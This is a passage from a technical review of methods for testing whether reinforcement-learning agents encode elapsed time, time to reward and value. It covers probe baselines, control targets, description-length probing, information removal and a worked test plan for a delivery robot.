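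Deverett and colleagues also trained a feedforward agent, which has no memory of earlier frames. It learned the gaze task more slowly and less accurately than the recurrent agent, and its waits were too close to the average at both ends of the range. To succeed at all, it needed some record of how much time had passed. The researchers found that record in its eye movements, which work as a clock in three stages:

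1. The agent's view depends on where it is looking, so each observation contains its gaze position. The policy can link each position to a small movement in a particular direction.
2. After the red flash, the gaze follows a fixed path. Its position on that path indicates how many frames have passed.
3. The yellow flash diverts the gaze onto another path towards the target. If the flash comes later, the gaze has moved further along the first path, and the second path takes longer to complete.

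The gaze position therefore records both the stage of the trial and the time. Deverett and colleagues call this strategy "autostigmergy", after the way some animals coordinate by leaving traces in their environment. They compare it to how rats in one study learned to time an interval by performing a fixed routine of movements.

A decoder could read elapsed time from the features of both the recurrent and feedforward agents, but for different reasons. The recurrent agent keeps its gaze almost still while it measures the interval, so the information must come from its internal state. The feedforward agent's features reflect elapsed time through gaze position, which is already in the observation. Fitting the same decoder to the raw observations would distinguish these cases. Holding the gaze still would also help, because the feedforward agent could no longer track time but the recurrent agent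 might still do so.

Even an internal clock may require little training. Deverett and colleagues trained another agent while keeping its recurrent layer fixed at its random initial weights, and it learned the task as well as the ordinary recurrent agent. The layers before and after the recurrent one could still learn, so they may have adapted to time information that the random layer already provided.

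Movement can also make it unclear whether the features encode time at all. Lin and colleagues built a version of their memory task in which the agent walks around a triangular arena during the delay. Many units again looked like time cells and ramping cells. They then measured how much information the units carried about time, location and the stimulus together, and shuffled one of these at a time. Only shuffling location reduced the information significantly. The apparent time cells may have been responding to the agent's location, which changed in a regular way during the delay.

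### Waiting for a hidden oven timer

In *Chronocooked*, Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026) inferred timing from behaviour alone. Their agent put an onion in an oven, waited for soup to cook and delivered it for a reward of 1. Cooking took between 4 and 24 steps, depending on the experiment, and the agent saw no timer and no signal that the soup was ready. Trying to take the soup too early had no effect.

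The main measure is the first oven check, the step from which the agent keeps trying to take the soup until it succeeds. In recurrent agents with 125 or 256 memory units, the time of the first check increased almost linearly with cooking time. The agent without memory started checking almost immediately at every cooking time.

This is evidence that the larger recurrent agents tracked time, but weak evidence that the agent without memory could not. Early checks carried no penalty, so checking from the start was an optimal policy. The agent without memory also succeeded in a variant that gave the full reward only for taking the soup at about the right time. When the timing had to be exact, it succeeded in one run.

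The agent may have used its position as a clock. Pednekar and colleagues tried to detect such strategies by counting the different action sequences that agents used while waiting. A single fixed sequence would suggest that the agent times the interval by its movements. The recurrent agents used many sequences, which suggests an internal clock. This measure is less conclusive than the first check, because an agent that times by its movements could have a different routine for each starting position.

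An agent that keeps time only through its movements can also time only limited intervals. A policy with no memory or randomness takes the same action whenever it sees the same observation, so once the agent returns to an earlier observation, it repeats the same loop unless something else changes. On a 5-by-3 grid where only the agent's position changes, it can therefore time at most about 15 steps, and fewer if counters occupy some of the cells. Longer intervals require memory, randomness or an environment with more distinct observations.

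### Time to reward from values at several discount rates

Researchers can design an agent's memory so that a linear decoder can recover elapsed time from it. *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory* (Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj, 2025) gives agents memory units that respond to a cue and then decay exponentially, each at its own fixed rate. After $t$ steps, a unit with decay rate $s$ has activity $e^{-st}$. A fixed linear layer combines these units into new ones that peak one after another, so the currently active unit indicates how long ago the cue appeared. The peaks widen in proportion to the elapsed time, which makes the memory less precise for older events.

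Values at several discount factors have the same mathematical form, but they look forward. If a single reward of size $R$ will arrive after $n$ steps, its value now is

$$V_\gamma = R\,\gamma^n .$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 after one step is worth 0.90 and a reward of 4 after 14 steps is worth 0.92, so an agent with only this discount factor can hardly distinguish them. At $\gamma = 0.6$, the values are 0.6 and 0.003. The ratio of a reward's value at $\gamma = 0.6$ to its value at $\gamma = 0.9$ is $(0.6/0.9)^n$, where $n$ is the delay in steps, so it depends on the delay but not on the size of the reward.

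In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) tested whether a decoder could use this pattern. Their artificial agents learned the value of a cue at discount factors of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99. In each episode, a single reward of size 1 to 10 arrived after 1 to 15 steps. A small non-linear network estimated the delay from the three values. After 2,000 training episodes, decoders given values from three different discount factors were more accurate than decoders given values from one. In a version where the three learners shared their values slightly, the network identified the exact delay in 82% of test episodes, against 7% for random guessing.

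The decoder has to be non-linear because doubling the reward doubles all three values, and therefore any weighted sum of them, without changing the delay. Ratios of the values also stay the same when the reward doubles. A linear transformation of the values can still estimate how much reward to expect at each future step, as the theory of discounting shows, but finding the step where that estimate peaks is also non-linear.

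The ratio is also useful before learning has finished. If all the learners start at zero and have the same learning rate, their early value estimates are too low by the same proportion at every discount factor, so the ratio is already correct. This argument assumes that rewards are positive and always arrive at the same time. In a test with incomplete learning, again with slightly shared values, the decoder was 92% accurate.

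These agents stored their values in tables, so the results show what information a set of values contains, not what a deep network learns to represent. Masset and colleagues also trained a deep agent to land a simulated spacecraft, with outputs for 25 additional discount factors, but did not decode time from its features. They compared each output with the actual discounted returns at $\gamma = 0.99$. Outputs with shorter horizons ranked states by their 0.99 value more accurately near the landing site, while those with longer horizons were more accurate far from it. An output trained at the matching discount factor may therefore not be the best predictor everywhere.

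Researchers at Indiana University are developing models that predict a timeline of future reward, with more detail for the near future. Such a model would give the time to reward without first combining values at several discount factors.

### Reading reward delays from dopamine neurons

Masset and colleagues applied the linear part of this method to mice. Dopamine neurons are thought to signal the difference between expected and received reward, the same error that drives temporal-difference learning. Each of four odours told the mouse that water would arrive after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. The analysis covered 50 neurons from eight mice and had three steps:

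1. For each neuron, fit the response to an odour with delay $\tau$ as $b + a\gamma^\tau$. This gives the neuron a baseline $b$, a gain $a$ and its own discount factor $\gamma$ per second. The average discount factor was 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.21.
2. Build a matrix $L$ with one row per neuron and one column for every tenth of a second up to 12 seconds. Each entry is the neuron's discount factor raised to the power of that delay.
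3. Take the responses $\boldsymbol\delta$ from the other half of the trials, with the baseline subtracted and the largest response scaled to 1, and find the reward timeline $\mathbf p$ that best explains them:

$$\hat{\mathbf p} = \arg\min_{\mathbf p}\; \lVert L\mathbf p - \boldsymbol\delta\rVert^2 + \alpha^2\lVert\mathbf p\rVert^2 .$$

The researchers then set negative entries to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. The formula is ridge regression, but the 50 neurons now act as the data points and the 120 moments in time as the weights. The penalty is essential because there are more weights than data points.

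The researchers measured the average distance between the decoded timeline and the true delay. This distance was smaller than for timelines decoded from shuffled neurons at all four delays. It was also smaller than for a model with a single discount factor at the three longer delays, but not at 0.6 seconds. Simulated neurons with the same number of trials gave similar accuracy, so the main limit on accuracy was probably the amount of data.

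The decoder never trains on time directly, but the discount factors in step 1 come from responses to the same odours with known delays. A better check uses discount factors from a different task, where mice moved along a virtual track towards a reward. For 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, the two sets of discount factors correlated at 0.45. A decoder built from the track data still did better than one with shuffled neurons at the three longer delays.

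The method assumes that each neuron discounts exponentially and contributes to its own value estimate. If all neurons shared one value estimate, the differences between their discount factors would disappear and the decoder would fail, as it did in a simulation. Mixing in 10% of a shared estimate did little harm. Whether the neurons have separate value estimates is not settled, because models with shared and separate values could both explain their activity on the virtual track. Most of the decoding combined neurons from different mice. In the two mice with enough neurons to analyse separately, decoding still worked but was slightly less accurate.

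### Different horizons across the striatum

Time horizons also vary between parts of the brain. In *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024) measured dopamine release in three parts of the striatum in rats. For each region, they found the length of reward history that best explained its dopamine response to a new reward. This length was shortest in the dorsolateral striatum, which is associated with movement, and longest in the ventral striatum, which is associated with motivation. The study did not decode the time to the next reward.

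Responses to sounds that predicted a reward a few seconds later fit the same pattern. They were weak in the dorsolateral region, as expected if that region discounts future rewards steeply. The ventral region responded strongly but was slow to distinguish a sound that meant a 75% chance of reward from one that meant no reward.

Mohebi and colleagues reproduced these differences in a recurrent network with three groups of units that learned values over time constants of 2, 10 and 1,000 seconds. The 1,000-second group was slowest to learn the difference between the sounds, because the current sound has little effect on the total reward expected over that long a period. With about 25 seconds between trials and a reward on half of them, 1,000 seconds covers roughly 40 trials and 20 rewards, and the current sound changes the expected total by at most 0.75. A long-horizon value probe has the same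 problem, because an event that matters a lot in the next few seconds may hardly affect the probe's target.

### One agent under both kinds of probe

Direct decoding and value probes can reach opposite conclusions about the same features. Suppose a cue starts a delay that ends in a reward, and the experimenter samples every step of the delay equally. The table shows the $R^2$ of linear probes for three agents, each with a single feature. (The calculation treats time as continuous.)

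| Task | Feature | Steps since cue | Steps to reward | Value, γ = 0.99 | Value, next 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay of 40 steps, reward of 1 | Steps since cue | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Delay of 20 or 60 steps, reward of 1 | Steps since cue | 1 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Delay of 40 steps, reward of 1 or 10 | Size of reward | 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.04 |

The first agent represents elapsed time perfectly. Someone who tested only the four-step value would miss this, because that value jumps from 0 to 1 near the end of the delay.

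In the second task, the cue indicates which delay to expect, but the feature does not retain this information. A decoder would again recover elapsed time perfectly. The value probe better reveals what is missing, because the feature carries little information about when the reward will arrive. Decoding the number of steps to reward reveals the same missing information and does not require choosing a discount factor.

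The third agent's feature has no information about time, and both time decoders correctly score zero on it. It still explains 97% of the variance in value at $\gamma = 0.99$. Most of that variance comes from the size of the reward, because waiting 40 steps reduces the value by only a third.

An experimenter who already has the features for a value probe can add elapsed time and time to reward as targets with almost no extra computation by reusing the same matrix inversion.

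## Testing whether the probe's finding is real and whether the agent uses it

A linear probe for value or time can fit well and still be misleading. The target may be predictable from something else in the features, such as the agent's position, or the regression may have enough features to fit almost anything. A probe can also fit badly because the features encode the information non-linearly. Even a correct result only describes what the features contain, and the agent may not use that information.

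### Value that follows from position

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to navigate unfamiliar environments. The network receives a record of exploration in a new environment, followed by a current state, and predicts the best next action. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it learns about the new environment only through its activations, a process called in-context reinforcement learning. The network was trained on examples of correct actions and has no critic, so its training didn't directly require it to compute values.

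Fang and Rajan fitted ridge regressions from the network's 512 features to $\gamma^d$, where $d$ is the number of moves to the goal, and tested them on new environments. In a 5-by-5 grid, the average error at $\gamma = 0.8$ was as low as 0.04. They suspected that the probe was relying on the grid's layout, so they replaced $d$ with the straight-line distance to the goal, which does not determine value because the agent cannot move diagonally. The probe's error was lower for this target, and they concluded that the network represents space rather than value.

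That comparison is weak evidence on its own because the two targets are very similar. With the goal in a corner and $\gamma = 0.8$, their correlation across the grid is 0.98. The straight-line target also varies less, with a standard deviation of 0.17 against 0.20, so a probe with the same $R^2$ on both targets would have a 16% lower error on the straight-line one. Other results support the conclusion better. Linear probes could also decode the agent's position and the angle to the goal. The network took shortcuts through squares missing from the exploration record in over 60% of tests, against 2% by chance.

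In mazes shaped like a branching tree, value decoding was reliable only within two or three steps of the reward, and the error rose with the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.4$ the fit was good, but a state three steps from the reward is then worth only 0.06, so the values hardly distinguish more distant states. Part of the rise in error occurs because the values vary more at higher discount factors. If the reward is at the end of a branch in the 127-state maze, guessing the best single value for every state gives an average error of 0.016 at $\gamma = 0.4$ and 0.081 at $\gamma = 0.8$. But $r^2$ adjusts for this variation, and it reached at most 0.53 at $\gamma = 0.8$, which shows that the linear fit is incomplete.

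Position also confounded probe results in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, a forum report on agents that play Pong, a two-player video game. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues trained a probe without value labels to find a quantity that has opposite signs for the two players, as value must when one player's gain is the other's loss. In some layers, the probe instead tracked which side the ball was on or approaching. This also reverses between the players, so it meets the condition as well as value does.

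A probe trained on the critic's outputs detected value information in the policy network. But the researchers did not measure how well any probe's predictions matched the true returns, and the critic predicted roughly even chances until the ball had passed a player.

### What the features add to a baseline

A probe on the raw observations shows how much of a result is possible without the network. For a recurrent agent, this baseline should include recent observations and the step count, since the network can use both. Probing untrained copies of the network shows how much comes from the architecture. In Reveron-Fonseca's recurrent agents, for example, probes for the time step reached over half of their final $R^2$ before the agents had any training.

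Subtracting the baseline's score can hide what the features contribute. In the earlier 1,000-step task, half of the episodes give a reward of 2 per step and the rest give none. If the observation shows the reward rate and the features contain only the remaining time, then at $H = 1{,}000$ the observation has an $R^2$ of 0.60 and the features have an $R^2$ of 0.20. The difference of −0.40 makes the features look worthless.

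Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by fitting one probe to the baseline $B$ and another to the baseline and the features $\phi$ together. With $R^2$ as the score, the contribution of the features is

$$R^2(B, \phi) - R^2(B),$$

which is $0.80 - 0.60 = 0.20$ in the example. The researchers used the method on language models. In one called RoBERTa, information about parts of speech had seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word itself was fading.

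The features can make a positive contribution without adding new information about time. If the baseline contains the step count and the features contain a nonlinear function of it, the features will improve the fit at some horizons. The network has then made the information easier to use, which is different from keeping track of time.

### Control targets

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how well a probe can learn meaningless labels. Their real task was to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it was barely better at the real task but much better at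 memorising. They call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network.

In a horizon probe, the time step can take the place of the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers a template from language models, where the labels were success or failure and success was more common early in a chain of reasoning. One control gave all states at the same position a single random label. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled control. Applied to value, the two controls are as follows:

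- Random value per step: the experimenter draws a random number for each time step and uses it as the target in every episode.
- Shuffling within steps: the experimenter swaps the true values among episodes at the same time step.

Shuffling the targets preserves the average value at each time step but breaks the link to everything else about the episode. In the task with two reward rates, a linear probe on features that contain the rate and the remaining time has an $R^2$ of 0.80 at $H = 1{,}000$. On shuffled targets, it falls to 0.20. The difference of 0.60 comes from information about the episode that the time step does not contain. If every step gave a reward of 1, shuffling would change nothing, because all episodes would have the same value at each step.

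The random value assigned to each step is harder to interpret. Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe can learn a random target. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this, after one of its probes scored 74% on random labels despite appearing selective by other tests. A random target can still depend on something the features encode, such as a word's identity.

A high score on this control would be evidence that the agent's features identify the time step. Over 1,000 steps, a single feature that counts steps exactly would score about 0.001, whereas a separate feature for each step would score 1. Having one feature per step lets the probe fit any function of time, so low error at every horizon would not show that the agent had learned anything about reward.

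An experimenter can also scramble the features and leave the targets unchanged. According to *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), the two approaches are equivalent if the scrambling is random.

### The effort a probe needs

A probe can reach the same final score on two sets of features but need far more data for one than the other. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difference by counting the bits a sender would need to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the features. The sender transmits a small first portion of the labels without a model. Both sides then fit the same probe to that portion, use it to compress the next one, and refit it on everything sent so far, repeating until all the labels are sent. The total number of bits is small only if the probe predicts well from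 little data.

An ordinary probe on the input layer of ELMo, a language model, was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Yet the real labels took 173 kilobits to transmit, compared with 302 for the random ones. The gap was wider one layer up, where the real labels took 96 kilobits and the random ones took 515.

Voita and Titov define the measure for labels, but it extends to numerical targets. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a probe saves

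$$\tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{1}{1-R^2}$$

bits per target compared with a constant guess, which is 1 bit at an $R^2$ of 0.75. Suppose that two representations both end at 0.75 on 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, but the probe gets there after 5 episodes with one and after 50 with the other. Ignoring any savings before that point, the totals are 95,000 and 50,000 bits. The final $R^2$ would hide this difference.

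The portions should consist of whole episodes. Overlapping returns are not independent, so the totals are only useful for comparing features at the same horizon.

### Should a probe be simple?

Hewitt and Liang's results favour probes with little capacity to memorise, but Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that one should always use the best probe available, however complex. They treat probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the target. Any probe gives a lower bound on this amount, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that has learned the task and features that encode the answer.

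Processing an input cannot add information about the target, and it loses none if different inputs always produce different features. So if an agent's features differ for every possible history, they contain all the available information about value at every horizon, even before training. The paper accepts that, by this argument, no measure of mutual information could show that such an agent had learned to track time.

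Hewitt and colleagues conclude that mutual information is the wrong thing to estimate. An encrypted document contains the same information as the original but is far less useful. They instead measure what a chosen family of probes can extract, and treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how the features encode the information.

In *Pareto Probing*, a follow-up to the mutual-information paper with several of the same authors, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) agree that accuracy alone reveals nothing about the features. But they show that relying on the simplest probes fails too, because with those probes a code that merely identifies each word beat the features of BERT, a widely used language model. They recommend plotting accuracy against complexity and comparing the whole curves. Probe complexity may matter less for ranking representations. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a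 review, mentions a few studies in which more complex probes scored higher but showed similar relative trends.

A deep agent's linear output layer is a reason to use linear probes regardless of this dispute, but it does not justify claiming that a property is absent. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls a negative result weak evidence because it shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point in the network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than linear probes in several languages.

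Using small networks of increasing size as probes can show how far the information is from a linear form. With an exact clock as the only feature, adding one rectified unit to the probe raises its $R^2$ for the 100-step value from 0.21 to 1. A scrambled count of the remaining steps would need hundreds of units. Both features contain the same information, but only the clock is close to a form that the agent could use.

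### Matching states and changing episode lengths

To separate time from the rest of the state, the experimenter can collect pairs of moments with the same observation and physical state but different amounts of time left. If $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the features at the two moments and $y_1$ and $y_2$ the targets, a linear probe with weights $\mathbf w$ predicts the difference as

$$\hat y_1 - \hat y_2 = \mathbf w^\top(\phi_1 - \phi_2).$$

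Anything that affects the features equally at both moments cancels out. A simple score is the share of pairs that the probe orders correctly, which is 50% by chance. The test is useful for agents with some memory of earlier observations, but pointless for a feedforward agent without a clock input, because identical observations always give it identical features.

New episode lengths help separate elapsed from remaining time. Suppose the experimenter fits a probe for remaining time on episodes of 1,000 steps and tests it on episodes of 600. A probe that relies on elapsed time will overestimate by 400 steps at every moment. The remaining time in the new episodes has a variance of $600^2/12 = 30{,}000$, so

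$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{400^2}{30{,}000} = -4.3.$$

A probe that relies on a feature tracking the actual remaining time would keep an $R^2$ of 1. Refitting the constant term on the new episodes would correct the 400-step error and make the two probes look the same, so the term should keep its original value.

### Removing information from the features

At the last hidden layer, the experimenter can calculate whether the agent's output depends on time. The matched pairs give the average change $\mathbf a$ in the features for each extra step of remaining time. If the critic's output is $\mathbf w_c^\top\phi + b$, the estimated value changes by $\mathbf w_c^\top \mathbf a$ per step. If that product is zero, this average change has no effect on the estimated value, however well a probe can decode time from the layer. The same calculation with the actor's weights shows whether its action scores depend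 on time.

In earlier layers, the effect passes through non-linear steps, so the experimenter has to change the features and run the rest of the network. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They fitted a linear classifier, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until a new classifier could do no better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

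| Information removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy before | Word accuracy after | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92% | 94% | 62% | 90% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 94% | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Grammatical relations | 76% | 94% | 7% | 12% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

The last row shows that a model can contain information it doesn't use. The probe identified the start of a phrase far more accurately than always guessing the most common label, which is right 59% of the time, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. The result for grammatical relations is less clear than it looks, because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage.

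Many studies remove only the direction that one probe used. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this is not enough, using networks trained on simple tracking tasks, such as determining whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. After one direction was removed, a new probe was usually as accurate as the old one, because the information was also present elsewhere in the features. On the odd-or-even task and one other, removing one direction reduced performance by at most 5%, which could suggest that the networks did not need the information. But when Jiang removed directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had, nine of ten combinations of network and task lost 78% to 98% of their performance above chance, compared with at most 4% when he removed the same number of random directions.

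There was one real case of unused information, a training run in which the network still solved the task after 23 directions had been removed and a new probe performed at chance level. Jiang also found that a probe worked best at a different layer from the one where removing its direction did the most damage. A high probe score is therefore a poor guide to where to intervene.

For a numerical target, one direction is enough if it is the right one. Let $\mathbf c$ be the vector of covariances between each feature and the target $y$. Removing that direction gives

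$$\phi' = \phi - \frac{\mathbf c^\top \phi}{\lVert \mathbf c \rVert^2}\,\mathbf c, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\phi', y) = \mathbf c - \frac{\mathbf c^\top \mathbf c}{\lVert \mathbf c \rVert^2}\,\mathbf c = 0 .$$

After this removal, no linear probe can beat a constant guess on the data used to compute $\mathbf c$. For value at nine horizons, removing the space spanned by nine such vectors is enough. A refitted probe on held-out episodes should confirm that the removal worked, though non-linear information may remain.

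Removing everything that correlates with value would also remove much of what the agent knows about its surroundings, so a drop in performance would be weak evidence that the agent uses time information. Remaining time is a better target for removal, but it may also correlate with other things, such as how far a robot has run. Elazar and colleagues checked for this kind of side effect by giving the network the true labels again and retraining the later layers. An experimenter could likewise give the agent the true remaining time as an extra input and retrain only its output layer. If performance recovers, the loss of time information is enough to explain the drop.

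### Shifting the decoded time

Changing information can reveal more than removing it. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) applies this approach to language models. In the two-state task of Pardo and colleagues, the best plan is to wait in state A and jump on the last step. If an agent has learned this, shifting its features to indicate that one step remains should make it jump early. Removing the time information might also make it jump at the wrong moment, but so might any other damage to the network.

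Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) combined decoding with control in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They trained networks to predict the next action of agents that visited a series of coloured locations. A linear probe could decode the agents' current subgoals, even though the networks never received them. In a six-layer network, decoding improved up to the fourth layer and remained strong through the last.

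The researchers then trained a linear controller for each subgoal. Each controller changed the features $\mathbf e$ at one layer to $\mathbf e + U\mathbf e$. Switching the controllers on in the right order let the networks complete longer sequences than they had seen in training. The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, even though the subgoal could still be decoded well at the end of the network. The later layers may still contain the subgoal after the network has used it to choose an action.

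The experiment shows that changing the features can steer behaviour towards a subgoal, but not that the networks normally use the directions the probe found, because the researchers trained the controllers separately to produce the right actions. To test that directly, they would have to shift the features along the directions in which the subgoals already differ.

Another test for agents with memory is to limit the history they can use. Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025) do this in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* to check their measure of memory use. They measure how strongly each past observation affects later outputs and calculate the average delay, then check the result by rebuilding the agent's memory from only the last $m$ observations at every step. In a task that required agents to repeat the observation from $k$ steps earlier, the average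 delay increased with $k$.

The sensitivity measure could miss an internal clock, because a network that adds one to a count at every step, whatever it observes, has no sensitivity to past observations. Rebuilding the memory would reveal the clock, because the count could never exceed $m$. But poor performance after such a change does not always mean that the agent needed the information. Limiting agents to one observation hurt performance even in pole balancing, where the current observation is nearly sufficient. The researchers suggest that the sudden change put the agents in unfamiliar conditions.

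### Training features to hide temporal order

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent the policy's features from encoding time. They trained agents on the Procgen games. In one game, two levels began with equivalent situations, but a trained agent needed 24 steps to finish one and 50 to finish the other. The best action was the same in both, but the values differed because the reward of 10 for reaching the goal was further away in one. At $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, the starting values would be 7.9 and 6.1.

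To predict such values, an agent has to recognise the level, perhaps by its background. A PPO agent trained on 200 levels produced value estimates that rose almost linearly during an episode, as if they were based on the number of steps remaining. An agent trained on 10,000 levels did not show this pattern and played better on new levels. This is another reason to test value probes on new levels.

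Raileanu and Fergus gave the policy and critic separate networks. Separation alone had made training much worse in earlier work, so they also trained the policy network to predict each action's advantage, which should vary less than value with the number of steps left. They then trained a discriminator network to tell from the policy's features which of two observations came first in an episode, and trained the policy network to make the discriminator as uncertain as possible. If no discriminator could recover the order, the features could not contain the number of steps left, since that number would reveal the order.

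Without the discriminator, this agent's average score on new levels was 162.3, on a scale where ordinary PPO scores 100. Adding the discriminator raised it to 163.7, well within the variation between runs. Trying to remove temporal order from the features therefore made little difference to the score. This result is consistent with a policy that does not need temporal order in these games, but the paper does not report probing the features again after this training, so they may still contain the order in a form this discriminator missed. Elazar and colleagues mention earlier work in which this kind of training failed to remove all of the targeted information.

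Training an agent this way also tests something different from removing information after training. An agent that never had access to time may learn another way to play, so its success would not show that an ordinary agent ignores time.

### A test plan for one agent

Suppose a delivery robot has a recurrent network whose actor and critic share the last hidden layer. A near trip takes 10 steps and earns a reward of 1, and a far trip takes 40 steps and earns 5. Far trips earn more per step, but the robot should switch to near ones when fewer than 40 steps remain. Half the episodes last 200 steps and half last 400. A light in the first observation shows the episode's length, and the robot never sees a clock. To know the remaining time, it has to remember the light and keep track of the steps.

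If the experimenter samples every step, linear probes for the remaining time have these scores:

| Features | R² |
|---|---|
| Memory of the light | 0.18 |
| Steps elapsed | 0.40 |
| Best possible function of steps elapsed | 0.45 |
| Memory of the light and steps elapsed | 1.00 |

The tests could proceed as follows:

1. Check the behaviour. If the robot keeps starting far trips with 30 steps left, its choice of trip gives no sign that it uses remaining time, whatever a probe can decode.
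2. Record the data. Freeze the robot, run several hundred episodes of each length and set some whole episodes aside. Pass the same observations through five untrained copies of the network. The targets are the remaining time and the values over 1, 10, 40, 100 and 400 steps, with two rollouts from some states to estimate the noise.
3. Compare with the baselines. Fit one probe to the current observation and step count, and another that also has the features. If the observation reveals nothing about the light, the features can add up to 0.60 for remaining time. If untrained features add as much as trained ones, there is no sign of learning.
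4. Run the control. Shuffle the remaining times among episodes at the same step and refit. Apart from chance variation, no probe should now score above 0.45 on held-out episodes. A score well above that on the real targets means that the features contain more than elapsed time.
5. Match the states. At step 150, find pairs with the robot in the same place but with 50 steps left in one episode and 250 in the other. Repeating this at other steps would show whether the memory of the light fades.
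6. Follow up a poor fit. Try networks with 4, 16 and 64 hidden units on the trained and untrained features. A probe on the full history would be no use as a comparison, because remaining time is just the length shown by the light minus the step count.
7. Change the length. Fit the probe for remaining time on 400-step episodes and test it on 200-step ones. If it relies on elapsed time, its $R^2$ will be −11. This would not prove that the features lack the remaining time, because the two are interchangeable within 400-step episodes and the regression may have picked either.
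8. Remove the remaining time. Take out the covariance direction, refit the probe to confirm that it fails, and watch which trips the robot chooses near the end. Compare this with removing a random direction, then give the robot the true remaining time and retrain only its output layer.
9. Shift the remaining time. When the robot is about to choose a trip with 250 steps left, move its features along the direction from the matched pairs until the probe predicts 30. Then do the reverse when 30 steps are left. Shifts of the same size in random directions serve as the comparison.

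If the robot uses the decoded time, the first shift should make it choose a near trip and the reverse shift a far one. General damage to the network is unlikely to produce both changes. If the shifts change the critic's estimate but not the choice of trip, the robot uses the time information to predict value, and something else determines when it switches.
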